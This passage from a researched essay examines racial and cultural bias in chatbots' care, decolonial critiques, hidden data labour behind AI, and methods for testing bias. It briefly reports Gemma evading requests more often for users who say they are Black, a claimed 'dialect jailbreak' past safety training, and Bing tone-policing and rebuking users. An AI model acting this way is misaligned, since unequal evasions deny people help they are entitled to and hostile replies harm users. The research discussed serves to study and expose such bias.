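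Eight prompts is a very small sample, and the publisher's account gives no scores or statistical tests. The other three pairs were about Black women, not from them. A request for information about HIV prevention in Black women is a request for material about race, so it is unsurprising that ChatGPT supplied some.

Even so, this result is compatible with the lower empathy that Gabriel and colleagues found. Chandler's student stated her race in a single sentence, while most people on Reddit reveal theirs, if at all, through their language and the details of their lives. A model may have learned to respond carefully and warmly when the word "Black" appears, but not when the writing only suggests that its author is Black. Hofmann and colleagues found this kind of covert bias, which appears when race is only implied, in models' opinions of speakers. Covert bias would also explain why GPT-4's racial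 gap was no longer statistically significant when Gabriel and colleagues told the model to take race into account.

But stating a race does not always bring better treatment. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) directly compared the effects of stated identity and dialect. The study had two small models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about politics, religion, race and gender. In some versions, the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, he gave no profile and wrote his instructions in African American, Singaporean or standard English.

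Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to fail to complete the sentence for a man who said he was Black than for one who said he was white. Nearly all these failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, rather than flat refusals. Gemma gave evasive replies 630 times when the user said he was Black, but only 116 times when the user wrote in African American English.

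Most of the drop in evasions seems to have come from leaving out the profile rather than from using dialect, because Gemma evaded 95 requests in standard English with no profile. Haq and Saldías instead conclude that dialect gets past the model's safety training, which they call a "dialect jailbreak". There is better evidence that stating a race has an effect, at least for this one model, and that effect is the opposite of what one would expect from the HIV study. But finishing a sentence from Wikipedia is very different from comforting somebody, and a model that is evasive in the first task could easily be warm in the second.

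A warm reply can also misjudge why someone is distressed. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026) audited models' replies to distressed writers who disclosed an identity. When that identity was marginalised, models could engage with the problem, validate the writer's feelings and point towards help, yet attribute the distress to the identity when nothing in the message supported this. For instance, a model might tell a Black student upset about a break-up that racism is exhausting. Such a reply could score as an improvement on a test that measured only empathy.

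ChatGPT's reply to Chandler's student may be a mild example. Wolters Kluwer interprets the reassurance about her doctor as an attempt to address the history of medical mistrust among Black Americans. But the student had said only that she didn't fully understand, not that she mistrusted her doctor. Some Black women would welcome the reassurance and others would find it presumptuous, but the study did not collect their views.

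### Small gaps and many users

Many of these gaps are small, but chatbots have many users. *The Parallel Consultation* cites a 2026 Pew survey in which 49 per cent of Americans said they used chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2023. Whether a small average gap matters at that scale depends on how it is spread.

Researchers need to count bad answers as well as compare averages, because a small average difference between groups can come from a few dangerous replies. If every reply to a Black user were 2 per cent less warm, probably nobody would notice, and the harm would not obviously be serious even across a million people. But if nearly all replies were identical and one in a thousand brushed off somebody who was thinking of suicide, the average would hardly move, yet ten million conversations would include ten thousand such replies. OpenAI counted bad answers when it estimated how often users'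 names led ChatGPT to give stereotyped ones.

The same people can also run into these gaps repeatedly. Someone who habitually leaves out "is" would have kept getting Rufus's error, which most other shoppers would never have seen. A patient can leave a biased therapist and hope the next one is better, but switching chatbots may not help, because all nine models that Omar and colleagues tested had the same tendencies.

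All of this assumes that differences in chatbots' replies affect people's lives, which none of these studies measured. Harvey and colleagues came closest to measuring a failure of service, because they checked whether each answer was right, but they invented the shoppers. Fleisig and colleagues recorded how real speakers of each dialect judged replies, but the replies were to other people's messages. The other studies compared the wording, tone or recommendations of the replies.

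Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that it would be better to measure how patients fare in treatment. Omar's team plans to pilot models in hospitals to measure their effects in practice, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. But a doctor in a hospital might catch a bad recommendation before it reached the patient, so a hospital trial could underestimate the harm to people who use chatbots on their own.

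## Why do critics call the care that chatbots offer colonial?

Some critics would object to a chatbot's care even if it gave every user the same reply and so passed any test for racial gaps in empathy or advice. They would object because the reply could rest on one culture's idea of what distress is and what relieves it. Suppose a grieving man hears his dead father's voice. A psychiatrist might call it a symptom, while his family might call it a visit and hold a ceremony. If a chatbot tells him to see a doctor, it gives him the psychiatrist's answer, whatever his family believes.

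Critics who call the care that chatbots offer colonial mean more than that a chatbot has misunderstood a user. *The sociology of artificial intelligence development and utilisation in Africa* explains the "coloniality of power", an idea from Latin American theory about hierarchies that have outlasted colonial rule. The idea covers control of the economy, political authority, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. The argument about chatbots is mostly about knowledge, meaning whose account of suffering counts, and to a lesser extent about who profits.

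### Who decides what counts as illness

In 2022 the computing researcher Sachin Pendse and colleagues called for a decolonial approach to digital mental health. They argue that colonial psychiatrists decided which kinds of suffering counted, and that digital tools may perpetuate those judgements. They want designers to put people's own experience ahead of rigid diagnoses, take the social causes of distress seriously and leave patients in control of their care.

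A tool can use a local language and still put the diagnosis first. *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (2026) describes a model that administers the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question test for depression, in Pidgin. Its developers wanted it to interpret the slang, metaphors and idioms in which Nigerians describe distress, but it must still fit what people say into nine questions that American researchers wrote. The standard questions let a clinic compare scores and see who needs help soonest, but they work less well for anyone whose trouble they don't cover.

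The Martinican psychiatrist Frantz Fanon, who trained in France, made a similar complaint about human doctors. In *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952), he argued that colonised people had to act white and use the coloniser's language to fit in, and that suppressing their own traditions made them ill. According to *The persistence of history*, he also thought that because white people dominated psychiatry, its theories could not account for what non-white patients went through. At a hospital in Blida, in French-ruled Algeria, he noticed that Arab patients were not engaging with treatments based on French assumptions, and he developed different ones.

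Tomičić and Gjorgjioska, of the ARETE Institute for Sustainable Prosperity, apply Fanon's analysis to AI in mental health. They argue that the technology carries assumptions about what a normal mind is, pushes other kinds of therapy aside and is part of a neocolonial economy. Mad in America, a webzine critical of psychiatry, reports in *Digital Mental Health Tools May Reinforce Global Inequalities, Colonialism* that the two want to go beyond technical fixes to the root causes of suffering.

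Fanon's own career complicates this argument. He practised psychiatry, a European discipline, and adapted it to his patients, so a treatment's Western origin can't be enough to make it colonial. It mattered that Fanon saw the treatment failing at Blida and had the power to change it, whereas a chatbot's developers may never see the conversation in which it fails somebody in Algiers.

### Automated care since ELIZA

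In *Care as a Tool, Care as a Weapon*, the historian Zeavin traces the hope of automating care to ELIZA, an early therapist program, though its creator, Weizenbaum, often argued that computers should not do this work at all. Companies have since sold digital care as a way to reach people ordinary services leave out, such as the poor, the housebound and patients who face racial discrimination. Zeavin argues that these people are also the most exposed to data collection and state intervention, which is sometimes fatal when police respond to a crisis.

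Zeavin also objects that apps shift the work of caring onto the patient. An app may ask a depressed person to write a gratitude list, count her steps and work through a course of therapy exercises by herself. Zeavin calls this "auto-intimacy", because the patient has become her own carer and the app rewards her for coming back. A company that avoids calling its product a therapy can also escape the regulators who oversee therapies, and can withdraw the product whenever it likes.

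The essay argues from history and examples that automated care tends to exclude and harm the people it promises to include. This claim is very broad and may be true of only some tools. A suicide-prediction system that alerts the authorities poses a danger that a diary app doesn't, and users need to know which kind of tool they have.

### What users told interviewers

In *The Typing Cure*, Song, Pendse and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 people in ten countries who had turned to chatbots such as ChatGPT for mental health support. They recruited partly through online forums about chatbots, so the sample probably leans towards people who liked the technology.

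Many of these users had found chatbots useful. Andre, in France, first tried ChatGPT when he was depressed, no psychologist was available and he didn't want to burden a friend. João, in Brazil, had stopped opening up to people after a therapist passed on his secrets. Riley, a Black American, could tell a chatbot about a sexual problem that he was uncomfortable discussing with professionals or friends.

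But the advice often seemed to come from another culture. Jiho, in South Korea, compared ChatGPT to "a person in California", helpful but poor at reflecting his culture. Aditi, in India, got suggestions that would not have worked in her family. ChatGPT recommended a Western kind of meditation to Farah, an Iranian woman in Switzerland who knew meditation only as prayer. When it told Umar, in Nigeria, to see a therapist, he found the idea European and said Nigerians would first tell you to pray.

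Umar's complaint is only partly about religion. He also said that Nigeria doesn't really have therapists, so an atheist in his town would have found the same advice useless. *AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots in Africa* (2026) reports fewer than two mental health workers per 100,000 people in the African region.

Several interviewees wrote in English although another language suited their feelings better. Jiho avoided Korean because ChatGPT handled its honorifics badly, and Mina, also in South Korea, felt she could recommend chatbots only to people fluent in English. This is close to what Fanon described, since getting help meant using a dominant language. However, the interviews date from when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. Newer models write much better Korean, so complaints about the older models' Korean are weak evidence of a lasting hierarchy.

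A chatbot can do more damage by misreading an idiom than by using clumsy grammar. *Whose bias gets coded?* cites a 2024 study in which the therapy chatbots Wysa and Woebot treated Indian users' remarks, such as "family pressure is my karma", as symptoms of depression. The speaker might have been depressed, or might have been explaining how she had come to terms with her relatives. A therapist who knew the expression would probably have asked her which she meant.

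But a chatbot that tries to allow for a user's background can also get it wrong. Mina, who is bisexual, thought ChatGPT's American context might make it more accepting than her parents, so advice that matched their views would have defeated her purpose in using it. The models in *CompAIssionate Other* that attributed a writer's distress to their identity made this kind of mistake. The audit calls the pattern "compassionate othering", a phrase from earlier research on medical students who interpreted a refugee patient's circumstances in terms of migration. The students meant well, and a designer who taught a chatbot to offer every Nigerian user a prayer might mean well too.

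The interviews complicate Pendse's earlier argument about control. Song and colleagues found that chatbots appealed to people partly because they evened out the unequal relationship between therapist and client. A user can rewrite a prompt, ignore the advice or delete the conversation, and the chatbot can't be offended.

The company's control over the chatbot limits that control. Qiao, in China, had a romantic relationship with her chatbot until an update made it less willing to talk to her as a lover, and she said she felt afraid. Dayo, in Nigeria, got an error message when she wrote about suicide, which left her feeling alone. Both cases show the power a distant company can have over someone in distress, but users in the United States have no more say over an update than Qiao did.

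### Tone policing by Bing

Tone policing means answering a complaint by criticising how the person makes it. If a woman says angrily that her landlord refuses Black tenants, and the reply is a request to be respectful, the conversation shifts from the landlord to her manners.

In *AI and racism* (2024), Appignani and Sanchez argued that Microsoft's Bing chatbot policed its users' tone and engaged in racial gaslighting, which means leading people to doubt their own perception of racism. They concluded that the chatbot disciplined users away from anti-racist criticism and "towards an ethos of white supremacy".

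The researchers reached this conclusion by holding conversations with the chatbot and interpreting them through critical discourse analysis, which examines how power works through language. This involves asking what a reply presents as reasonable, who gets to set the terms and which points go unanswered. The method suits the study of tone policing, because a polite request to calm down contains no offensive words for an automatic filter to catch. A close reading shows what a reply does in a conversation, but it can't show why the system produced it.

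Ordinary safety wording is an obvious alternative explanation. Companies train chatbots to calm heated conversations, and a stock request for respect would look like tone policing whenever the subject was racism. Bing also gave defensive replies on matters unrelated to race. Fortune (2023) describes a user who said it became rude after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. Willison (2023) reproduces part of an Associated Press story in which the chatbot called it "unfair and inaccurate to portray me as an insulting chatbot" and asked the agency not to cherry-pick. Microsoft said very long chats could produce a tone it had not intended.

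Safety wording would be enough to explain Bing's comments on tone if it had made them just as often when people complained angrily about parking fines, but not if even calm complaints about racism had drawn more of them. Until somebody makes that comparison, the claim that the chatbot pushed users towards white supremacy goes beyond the evidence.

The claim that the replies are tone policing is easier to defend. The same script can hurt some people more than others. Someone who has often been told she is too angry about racism will take a request for respect differently from someone with a parking fine, whatever the company intended.

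### Objections to care without a carer

In *Unequal Benefits, Unequal Harms*, a July 2026 discussion paper from the Centre for Mental Health, Gilbert doubts that culturally better chatbots would be enough. He writes as a patient who turned to ChatGPT while cutting down an anxiety medicine. It explained his withdrawal symptoms and helped him plan smaller reductions, but he began consulting it more and more, until his therapist told him to stop. He still uses it, mainly to reflect on his day.

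Gilbert describes improving the tools' content as "a narrow and reductionist approach", because it can leave people alone with software when they need a relationship. He fears that health services will use chatbots to manage demand, and that marginalised people will be the ones who never reach a human.

BEAM, an American collective for Black mental health, takes a similar position in *AI is not care. It is a tool* (2026). It argues that AI has no accountability or lived experience and can't replace a community. BEAM doesn't endorse using AI, partly because data centres consume electricity and water, but it accepts that some people will. It acknowledges that chatbots can suggest journal prompts or help organise thoughts, and advises users to ask, "Is this tool helping me connect or withdraw?"

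A white pensioner whose doctor offers him an app instead of a therapist could raise both objections, so neither depends on colonial history. Race becomes relevant when we ask which patients get an app instead of a therapist.

In *AI companies are adopting 'care language'*, a post for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney object to companies such as Anthropic describing their products in terms of genuine care. They worry about "care-washing", in which companies use warm words to disguise products that mainly serve the company. They also worry that people will expect less of care once they accept that software can provide it. And they find it ironic that powerful, male-dominated companies borrow the moral authority of carers, many of them women, whom society has long undervalued. This recalls Roberts's point that the honour and the labour of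 housework went to different people.

Emmer De Albuquerque Green and her co-authors come closest to the charge of colonialism when they discuss data. Care homes and clinics that use AI may record how frail people move, speak and behave, and remote companies can profit from the records. Other writers have called this extraction a new colonialism. The comparison fits how the profit flows, but companies also collect data from patients in Oxford, so it doesn't yet explain why some groups should lose more than others. Green and her co-authors also concede that the companies' language might make caregiving more visible. They offer no evidence that carers have lost money or support because of that language, which is the harm that would matter most.

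### When there is nobody else to ask

These critics mostly compare chatbots with good human care, which many people can't get. In England only about half of people with common mental health problems receive treatment, and African governments often spend less than one per cent of their health budgets on mental health. Chatbots can do some good in the meantime. Gilbert cites a 2026 trial in which depressive symptoms fell significantly more in people who used either ChatGPT or a purpose-built chatbot than in a control group.

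Some people would choose a chatbot even if they had a therapist. Mina wanted a listener without her parents' prejudices, and João wanted one that couldn't gossip. Black patients may have a further reason to be cautious about professionals. *Digital Mental Health Through an Intersectional Lens* reports that clinicians have disproportionately diagnosed them with psychotic disorders, and that they experience high rates of compulsory hospitalisation. A chatbot can't commit anyone to hospital, so someone who fears being committed may find BEAM's advice to combine AI with professional care hard to follow, even if it is sound.

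In an American poll that Gilbert cites, 21 per cent of Black adults and 19 per cent of Hispanic adults had relied on AI for mental health advice, compared with 12 per cent of white adults. The figure was 30 per cent for people without health insurance and 14 per cent for people with it. Supporters can take these numbers as proof that chatbots reach people whom services miss. Gilbert finds them disturbing, because the people with the least access to care may also be the most at risk of harm from AI. The poll is consistent with both readings because it didn't record how users fared.

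Changes in human services after a chatbot is adopted would be stronger evidence. A preliminary study of a self-referral chatbot in England's health service found that it helped referrals among Asian and Black British people. That counts against Zeavin's claim that such tools exclude the people they promise to include. But this chatbot directed people to human care, so Gilbert and BEAM's main objection doesn't apply to it. Their fear would come true if a health service adopted a chatbot therapist and then cut its therapy posts.

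The access argument justifies offering a chatbot to somebody who has no other care, but it doesn't justify bad advice. It also gets weaker if governments use chatbots as a reason not to train therapists.

### Colonial or culturally mismatched?

Advice that suits one culture can fit badly in another. An American teenager who asked a chatbot built around Korean family life about moving out at eighteen might get an answer as odd as Aditi's. Critics who call chatbots' care colonial are also making a claim about power. *Decoloniality impact assessment for AI* describes coloniality as a structural condition that shapes who builds AI, who it serves and whose ways of knowing people treat as legitimate.

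The complaints in the interviews are not confined to former European colonies. Britain ruled Nigeria and India, but Jiho's South Korea was a Japanese colony, and no European power formally colonised Farah's Iran. Distance from California would explain the pattern just as well, although 21 people are too few to establish one. A decolonial critic can answer that coloniality means a present hierarchy that extends beyond former colonies. That definition is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test because almost any American product sold abroad would then count as colonial.

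An experimental South African chatbot could help distinguish the two explanations. *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) describes a model that keeps cognitive behavioural therapy, a Western treatment that works on habits of thought, but is tuned on simpler language, spiritual references and Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which people become persons through others. Clinical psychologists reviewed the model, but the developers had not yet tested it with users.

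Suppose South Africans liked a care chatbot, and a foreign company then bought it, kept the records and could rewrite it overnight. If users still didn't complain, cultural mismatch would be enough to explain the problem critics call colonial. If they objected that they couldn't challenge a diagnosis, find out where their records had gone or stop an update, better cultural knowledge would not solve their problem. Even then, critics would need to show that the company gave its American users more say. Otherwise the complaint would be about the power technology companies have over everyone, and "colonial" would be the wrong word for it.

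## Whose work stands behind a caring chatbot?

Some critics also call chatbots colonial because badly paid workers in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines help make them. These workers label text and pictures for models to learn from, filter out violence and pornography, and check the software's output. At least one worker suspects he also wrote affectionate messages on behalf of an AI companion.

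### Machines as stand-ins for servants

*Surrogate Humanity* (Atanasoski and Vora, 2019) argues that robots, AI and service apps stand in for the racialised workers who used to free other people from drudgery. It starts from Saidiya Hartman's argument that the master's freedom depended on the enslaved person's captivity. A machine can now occupy the lower position, so its owner can feel free without seeing a servant. Atanasoski and Vora use "technoliberalism" to mean the belief that technology will end both drudgery and racial difference. *Disenchanting Technoliberalism*, Schnepf's (2021) review of the book, explains that they consider this belief false because the technology still relies on exploited workers and hides them.

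Atanasoski and Vora give the example of Alfred, an American start-up, in an earlier article that grew into the book. Subscribers paid $99 a month for someone to buy their groceries, collect their dry cleaning and manage their cleaners. The company called each worker "Alfred". Subscribers didn't have to hand over their keys, because the company could have a copy cut from a photograph. One technology journalist worried about unfair labour practices but signed up for a trial anyway, because coming home to finished errands sounded amazing. Atanasoski and Vora think the service appealed to people who would be uncomfortable with a live-in butler.

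Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where employers post small computer tasks with a price for each, hides people in a similar way. Amazon jokingly advertised it as "artificial artificial intelligence" because humans did work that seemed to be done by a program. Phan mainly objected that Alexa's voice hides the servants of the past, whereas Mechanical Turk hides living workers who are owed pay.

Atanasoski and Vora call the hidden work racialised because it supports an idea of freedom and leisure that came from empire. They do not claim that only Black, brown or Asian people do it. Their theory can therefore include workers like Sherry Stanley, whom Irani quotes in *Turkopticon* describing how she did Mechanical Turk tasks on a farm in West Virginia. For the same reason, no count of workers by race or country could prove the theory wrong. The narrower claim that this work falls mainly on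 people in or from former colonies can be tested, but only with such a count.

### Samasource and two meanings of care

*Artificial Intelligence, Microwork, and the Racial Politics of Care* (Chaar López and Sánchez, 2024) examines one company, Samasource, now called Sama. Leila Janah founded it as a non-profit in 2008 to "give work rather than aid". In 2009 she taught a small group of refugees in Kenya's Dadaab camp to do data tasks for Microsoft and a Silicon Valley outsourcing firm, and the company later hired workers in Kenya, Uganda and Haiti. They did microwork, or small pieces of a large data project. A worker might outline the cars in a street scene so that a self-driving car could learn to recognise them. Sessions lasted six to eight hours, and most workers stayed about eight months.

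Chaar López and Sánchez use "care" in two senses. Samasource cared for poor people by giving them jobs, and the workers cared for AI systems by supplying and correcting their data. Following feminist scholars of technology, they stress that care can harm the people it is supposed to help. In their view, Samasource's care tied mostly Black workers to insecure jobs that kept a rich industry running.

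The first sense fits the history well, since the employers Glenn described also thought they were doing Black and Mexican women a kindness by hiring them. The second sense stretches the word too far, because most microwork is not what people usually mean by care work. Outlining parked cars is much closer to a mechanic's job than to a nurse's, and nobody would call a mechanic a carer for looking after an engine.

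It is also unclear that the jobs left workers worse off. Janah said that their average income rose from $2.20 to $8.15 a day, but those figures came from the company's own surveys. A randomised trial gives better evidence. For *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) assigned applicants to training, to training plus a referral for a job at Sama, or to a control group. J-PAL's summary of the trial, *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, reports that it involved 1,115 young people on low incomes and that training plus a referral raised earnings by 37 per cent. Chaar López and Sánchez cite the trial as finding that 40 per cent of workers who received both went on to higher-paying jobs. The 37 per cent figure does not show how many workers moved to better-paid jobs, since a few large pay rises could produce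 the same average.

The trial is evidence that Samasource didn't make its workers poorer. It doesn't show that the pay was fair, because people with few other options can gain from a job that still underpays them. To judge fairness, we would also need to know what Samasource's clients paid and how much of it reached the workers.

Chaar López and Sánchez begin their legal argument with California's Assembly Bill 5, a 2019 law that treated gig workers as employees unless they met several conditions, including freedom from the hiring company's control. Proposition 22, which companies such as Uber and DoorDash backed and voters passed in 2020, made app-based workers independent contractors again. Uber's chief executive promoted the change as giving workers "new benefits and protections with the same flexibility". In Chaar López and Sánchez's view, this language of care concealed a loss of rights.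 They add that some grocery chains soon dismissed their own delivery staff and used DoorDash's cheaper contractors.

The comparison with Samasource works better as an account of rhetoric than as a legal argument. Samasource's workers worked set sessions and couldn't choose their tasks, so they would probably have counted as employees under the 2019 law, but that law doesn't apply in Nairobi. Chaar López and Sánchez recognise this problem, arguing that legal debates about who counts as an employee tend to consider only domestic workers and so miss the foreign workers the industry depends on. They don't propose a law that would cover those workers. Such a law could hold the American client responsible for conditions at its suppliers, whatever the supplier calls its staff.

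The chapter relies on the plans and public statements of Samasource and its funders. Chaar López and Sánchez say later research should observe the workers and ask how they understand their jobs.

### A companion in Nairobi

One such account comes from Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who trained to work in air cargo, couldn't find a job in it and became a data labeller at Sama. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* describes how he spent eight hours a day watching pornography for a data-labelling company and recording what happened in each frame. After that he started a second job, sending intimate messages to strangers.

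*The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor* (Asia, 2025) describes the second job. It appeared through the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which workers from countries including Venezuela, Syria, Kenya and Germany report on their own conditions (Dachwitz, *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories*). New Media Services had advertised for a "text chat operator", and Asia found himself playing three to five invented people at once. On the same day he might be Jessica, a lesbian student from California, and Joe, a gay man from Florida. Several operators shared each profile across shifts, so he had to read the earlier messages to keep the story consistent, and sometimes to find out what race the character was.

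He earned five cents a message, and each message had to reach a minimum length. At that rate he had to send 163 messages to make the $8.15 a day that Janah reported for Samasource's workers. He couldn't refuse or skip a conversation. He told men he loved them while his wife and their children slept in the same room. A non-disclosure agreement stopped him from telling his wife what he did, and she thought he was fixing servers.

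It is much less certain that any of this involved a chatbot. In his preface, Asia says he was "impersonating and training AI companions", but later he presents this as a suspicion. Users sometimes tested whether he was real, and the platform recorded his messages and response times. He concluded that the company was probably using his messages to train a companion, or that users had paid for an AI girlfriend and were getting him instead. The company never confirmed either. Its regular checks that operators weren't bots don't settle the question, because it would want real people whether it was selling human conversation or collecting it as training data. 404 Media is more definite, calling him the human labour behind AI sex bots.

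Asia also interviewed seven colleagues. One said the job had damaged her church work, and another's partner left with their two-year-old son. Their accounts make it unlikely that Asia's distress was unique to him. But he chose whom to interview, and people who hated the job may have been more willing to talk. The testimony is good evidence that some Kenyans did this work and suffered for it, but not of how common the work is or how many AI companions have a person typing for them.

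If Asia's suspicion is right, his case fits a racialised care role better than any other in the literature on hidden labour, because his work supplied comfort and attention, unlike labelling tasks such as outlining cars. Users gave their affection to a persona from California or Florida, while Asia did the work in a Nairobi slum for very little pay. Roberts found a similar split between mothers and nannies.

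### Call centres

Call-centre workers are in a different position, because a chatbot may replace them. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, the first such falls since at least 2009. In the middle-income countries studied, only 10.8 per cent of workers who left moved to better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

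The Philippines seems to be an exception. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a column by the economist JC Punongbayan, reports that Philippine contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. South Africa's industry body also reported growth, with 26,346 new jobs serving foreign clients in 2025/26 (Mzekandaba, *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave*, 2026).

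These figures can all be right. The global decline began in rich countries, and some of their work may have moved to cheaper ones. The Philippine total also covers more than call centres. But the Philippine growth may not last. Revelio Labs found that call-centre employment in middle-income countries had stalled or fallen since ChatGPT's launch, while other office work kept growing. Ammachchi (2026) reports in *The Philippine Paradox* that hiring in the Philippines is already slowing, though revenue is still rising.

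None of these totals measures the effect of chatbots. Punongbayan points out that Philippine firms might have hired even more people without automation. The worldwide fall coincided with the spread of chatbots, but other things could have contributed to it. AI also doesn't always replace workers. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped customer-support staff resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour, with the least experienced gaining most.

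Some call centres also use software, such as that made by the American company Sanas, to change a worker's accent during a call, so that an agent in Manila can sound American to a customer in Ohio. Phan's criticism of Alexa's voice applies more directly here, because the software hides a particular person who is on the line. Its use also implies that an American accent is neutral, since customers aren't sold a filter to make them sound Filipino. But an agent may be glad of it if callers understand her sooner and insult her less. Whether it helps or demeans her depends a lot on whether she can turn it off and whether her employer pays her more for the calls it makes easier.

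### A care role or a separate wrong?

Poor treatment of data workers doesn't by itself show that a chatbot reproduces a racialised care role. If Amazon paid everyone who worked on Alexa a generous salary, Alexa would take orders in the same white-sounding voice, and Phan's complaint would still apply. Conversely, Samasource's workers would have had the same grievances about pay and security if every picture they labelled had been used for self-driving cars rather than chatbots.

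Centre for Care's *AI in care* (2025) gives an example that seems to connect the two. Charlotte, who had a stroke, was testing a technology that taught Alexa to understand her speech so she could control her lamps and fan. Xiao Fang, a 17-year-old on the Echo production line, put protective film on about 3,000 of the devices a day, and her hours had risen from eight a day to ten, six days a week. It is unjust if Charlotte's independence depends on Xiao Fang's exhaustion. But the injustice lies in how the factory treats Xiao Fang, not in what Alexa does for Charlotte, because Xiao Fang would have been just as tired if the factory had made toys.

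Critics can reply that the friendly manner and the hidden labour support each other, because a companion that seems to care effortlessly gives its user no reason to ask who is working. This is plausible, but it is also true of other products, such as cheap clothes. The argument becomes specific to care when the hidden person is doing the caring, as Asia may have been, and when race or colonial history helps to explain why that person has the job. Asia took his job because he couldn't find work in aviation and Sama paid too little to live on. To tie that to colonial history, critics would need to show why companies recruit for such jobs in Nairobi, and whether they offer operators elsewhere better terms.

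Treating the two wrongs separately also makes it easier to see what would help. Atanasoski and Vora think it is not enough to reveal the workers behind a technology. The journalist who tried Alfred knew about the workers and signed up anyway, which supports their view. Asia wants companies to disclose how chat services, dating platforms and AI companions are connected, and wants workers to have a say in how AI is built. A company could do both without changing what its chatbot says to users.

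## How can a chatbot be tested for these patterns?

Researchers study a chatbot's presentation, casting and treatment of users by reading what it writes and counting patterns in it, comparing how it replies to nearly identical messages, and questioning models and people.

### Reading, counting and comparing

For a close reading, a researcher chooses a set of adverts or transcripts, decides what to look for and interprets each passage in context. Phan read Amazon's commercials this way, and Appignani and Sanchez read conversations with Bing. Close reading can catch polite tone policing that a word filter would miss, but a reader who expects servility will tend to find it. She can reduce that risk by saying beforehand what would count against her interpretation, and by asking a second person to read the material without knowing her conclusions. Even a careful reader can't tell from a few passages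 how common a pattern is.

To test for these patterns, researchers send a chatbot the same request hundreds or thousands of times, code each character's role, race and gender by fixed rules, and compare the totals with a benchmark. Shieh and colleagues counted roles in 500,000 stories this way. With so many stories, a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the results still depend on the coding rules. A count based on first names misses a character whose race the story conveys only through her neighbourhood or her grandmother's recipes. The results also apply only to the requests the researchers chose, which may be unlike anything users ask.

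A counterfactual test, such as Harvey and colleagues' audit of Rufus, compares a chatbot's replies to two versions of a message. Ideally, the researcher sends each version many times and has somebody score the replies without knowing which version produced which. In a related method, matched guise probing, researchers ask a model to judge the speakers of two dialects.

A chatbot can answer the same message differently each time, so some difference between two replies is normal. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) allows for this by collecting three sets of answers, two for one persona and one for another. The two sets for the same persona show how much the answers vary by chance. A difference between personas suggests bias only if it is larger than this chance variation.

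### Questioning personas and people

In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang and colleagues gave psychological questionnaires to race-coded personas. The method is inexpensive, and the scores are easy to compare because every persona answers the same questions. But a questionnaire records only what a model writes about a character, so it can't show how that character treats people.

*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) observes behaviour instead. For each of eight models, the researchers had two copies talk to each other, one with an assigned identity and one without. They measured how firmly the first kept its position and how receptive the second was, and produced 8 million transcripts. A similar test would suit claims about servility, since a persona that agrees with "I do what is expected of me" on a questionnaire but defends a correct answer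 against a bullying user is not very submissive. However, the simulated user would need to bully the way a person does, and another copy of the model may not.

In an experiment on users, researchers randomly assign people to versions of an assistant that differ in one respect, then measure what they think or do. This is the best way to test claims about effects on people, such as Phan's claim that Alexa's white voice hides the history of domestic service. But these experiments are expensive, and most sessions are short, while people use a voice assistant for years. Participants who guess that a study is about race may also behave better than usual.

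Interviews can uncover harms that nobody had thought to measure, such as Qiao's fear after an update changed the chatbot she loved, but they can't show how common those harms are. They are also bad at detecting unequal treatment, because a woman whose name gets her a slightly colder reply never sees the warmer one someone else would have got.

### OpenAI's test with user names

OpenAI ran the largest counterfactual test of this kind on real requests to ChatGPT. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) studied fairness to the person using the chatbot, rather than to a job applicant or borrower whom someone else uses it to assess. ChatGPT can store a user's first name in its Memory feature, and at the time it had access to a name in about 15 per cent of chats.

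The test works like a 2004 experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious job applications. Applicants with names such as Emily or Greg got 50 per cent more callbacks than applicants with names such as Lakisha or Jamal. Eloundou and colleagues tested ChatGPT instead of employers. They took 1.1 million English requests that subscribers had sent up to early January 2024, removed personal details and had a model sort them into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or giving medical advice. They then generated new replies as if the user had a different name. They used 30 names to compare women with men and another 320 to compare Asian, Black, Hispanic and white users of each gender.

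They replayed only the opening message of each conversation. If ChatGPT's first reply had changed, the real user might have written something else next, so the rest of the conversation would no longer have made sense.

The model GPT-4o graded the replies, partly so that fewer people would see private chats. The researchers gave it a request and two replies, but not which group had received which reply. For gender, it chose one of three answers: giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype, the reverse would, or neither would. It graded each pair twice, with the order swapped. The researchers hid the groups because, when they had identified them, GPT-4o called nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they switched the labels.

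Some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. One request was for "5 simple projects for ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT chose each meaning half the time regardless of the user's name, the woman would get education and the man engineering in a quarter of pairs, and the reverse would happen in another quarter. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones, which in this case would leave zero.

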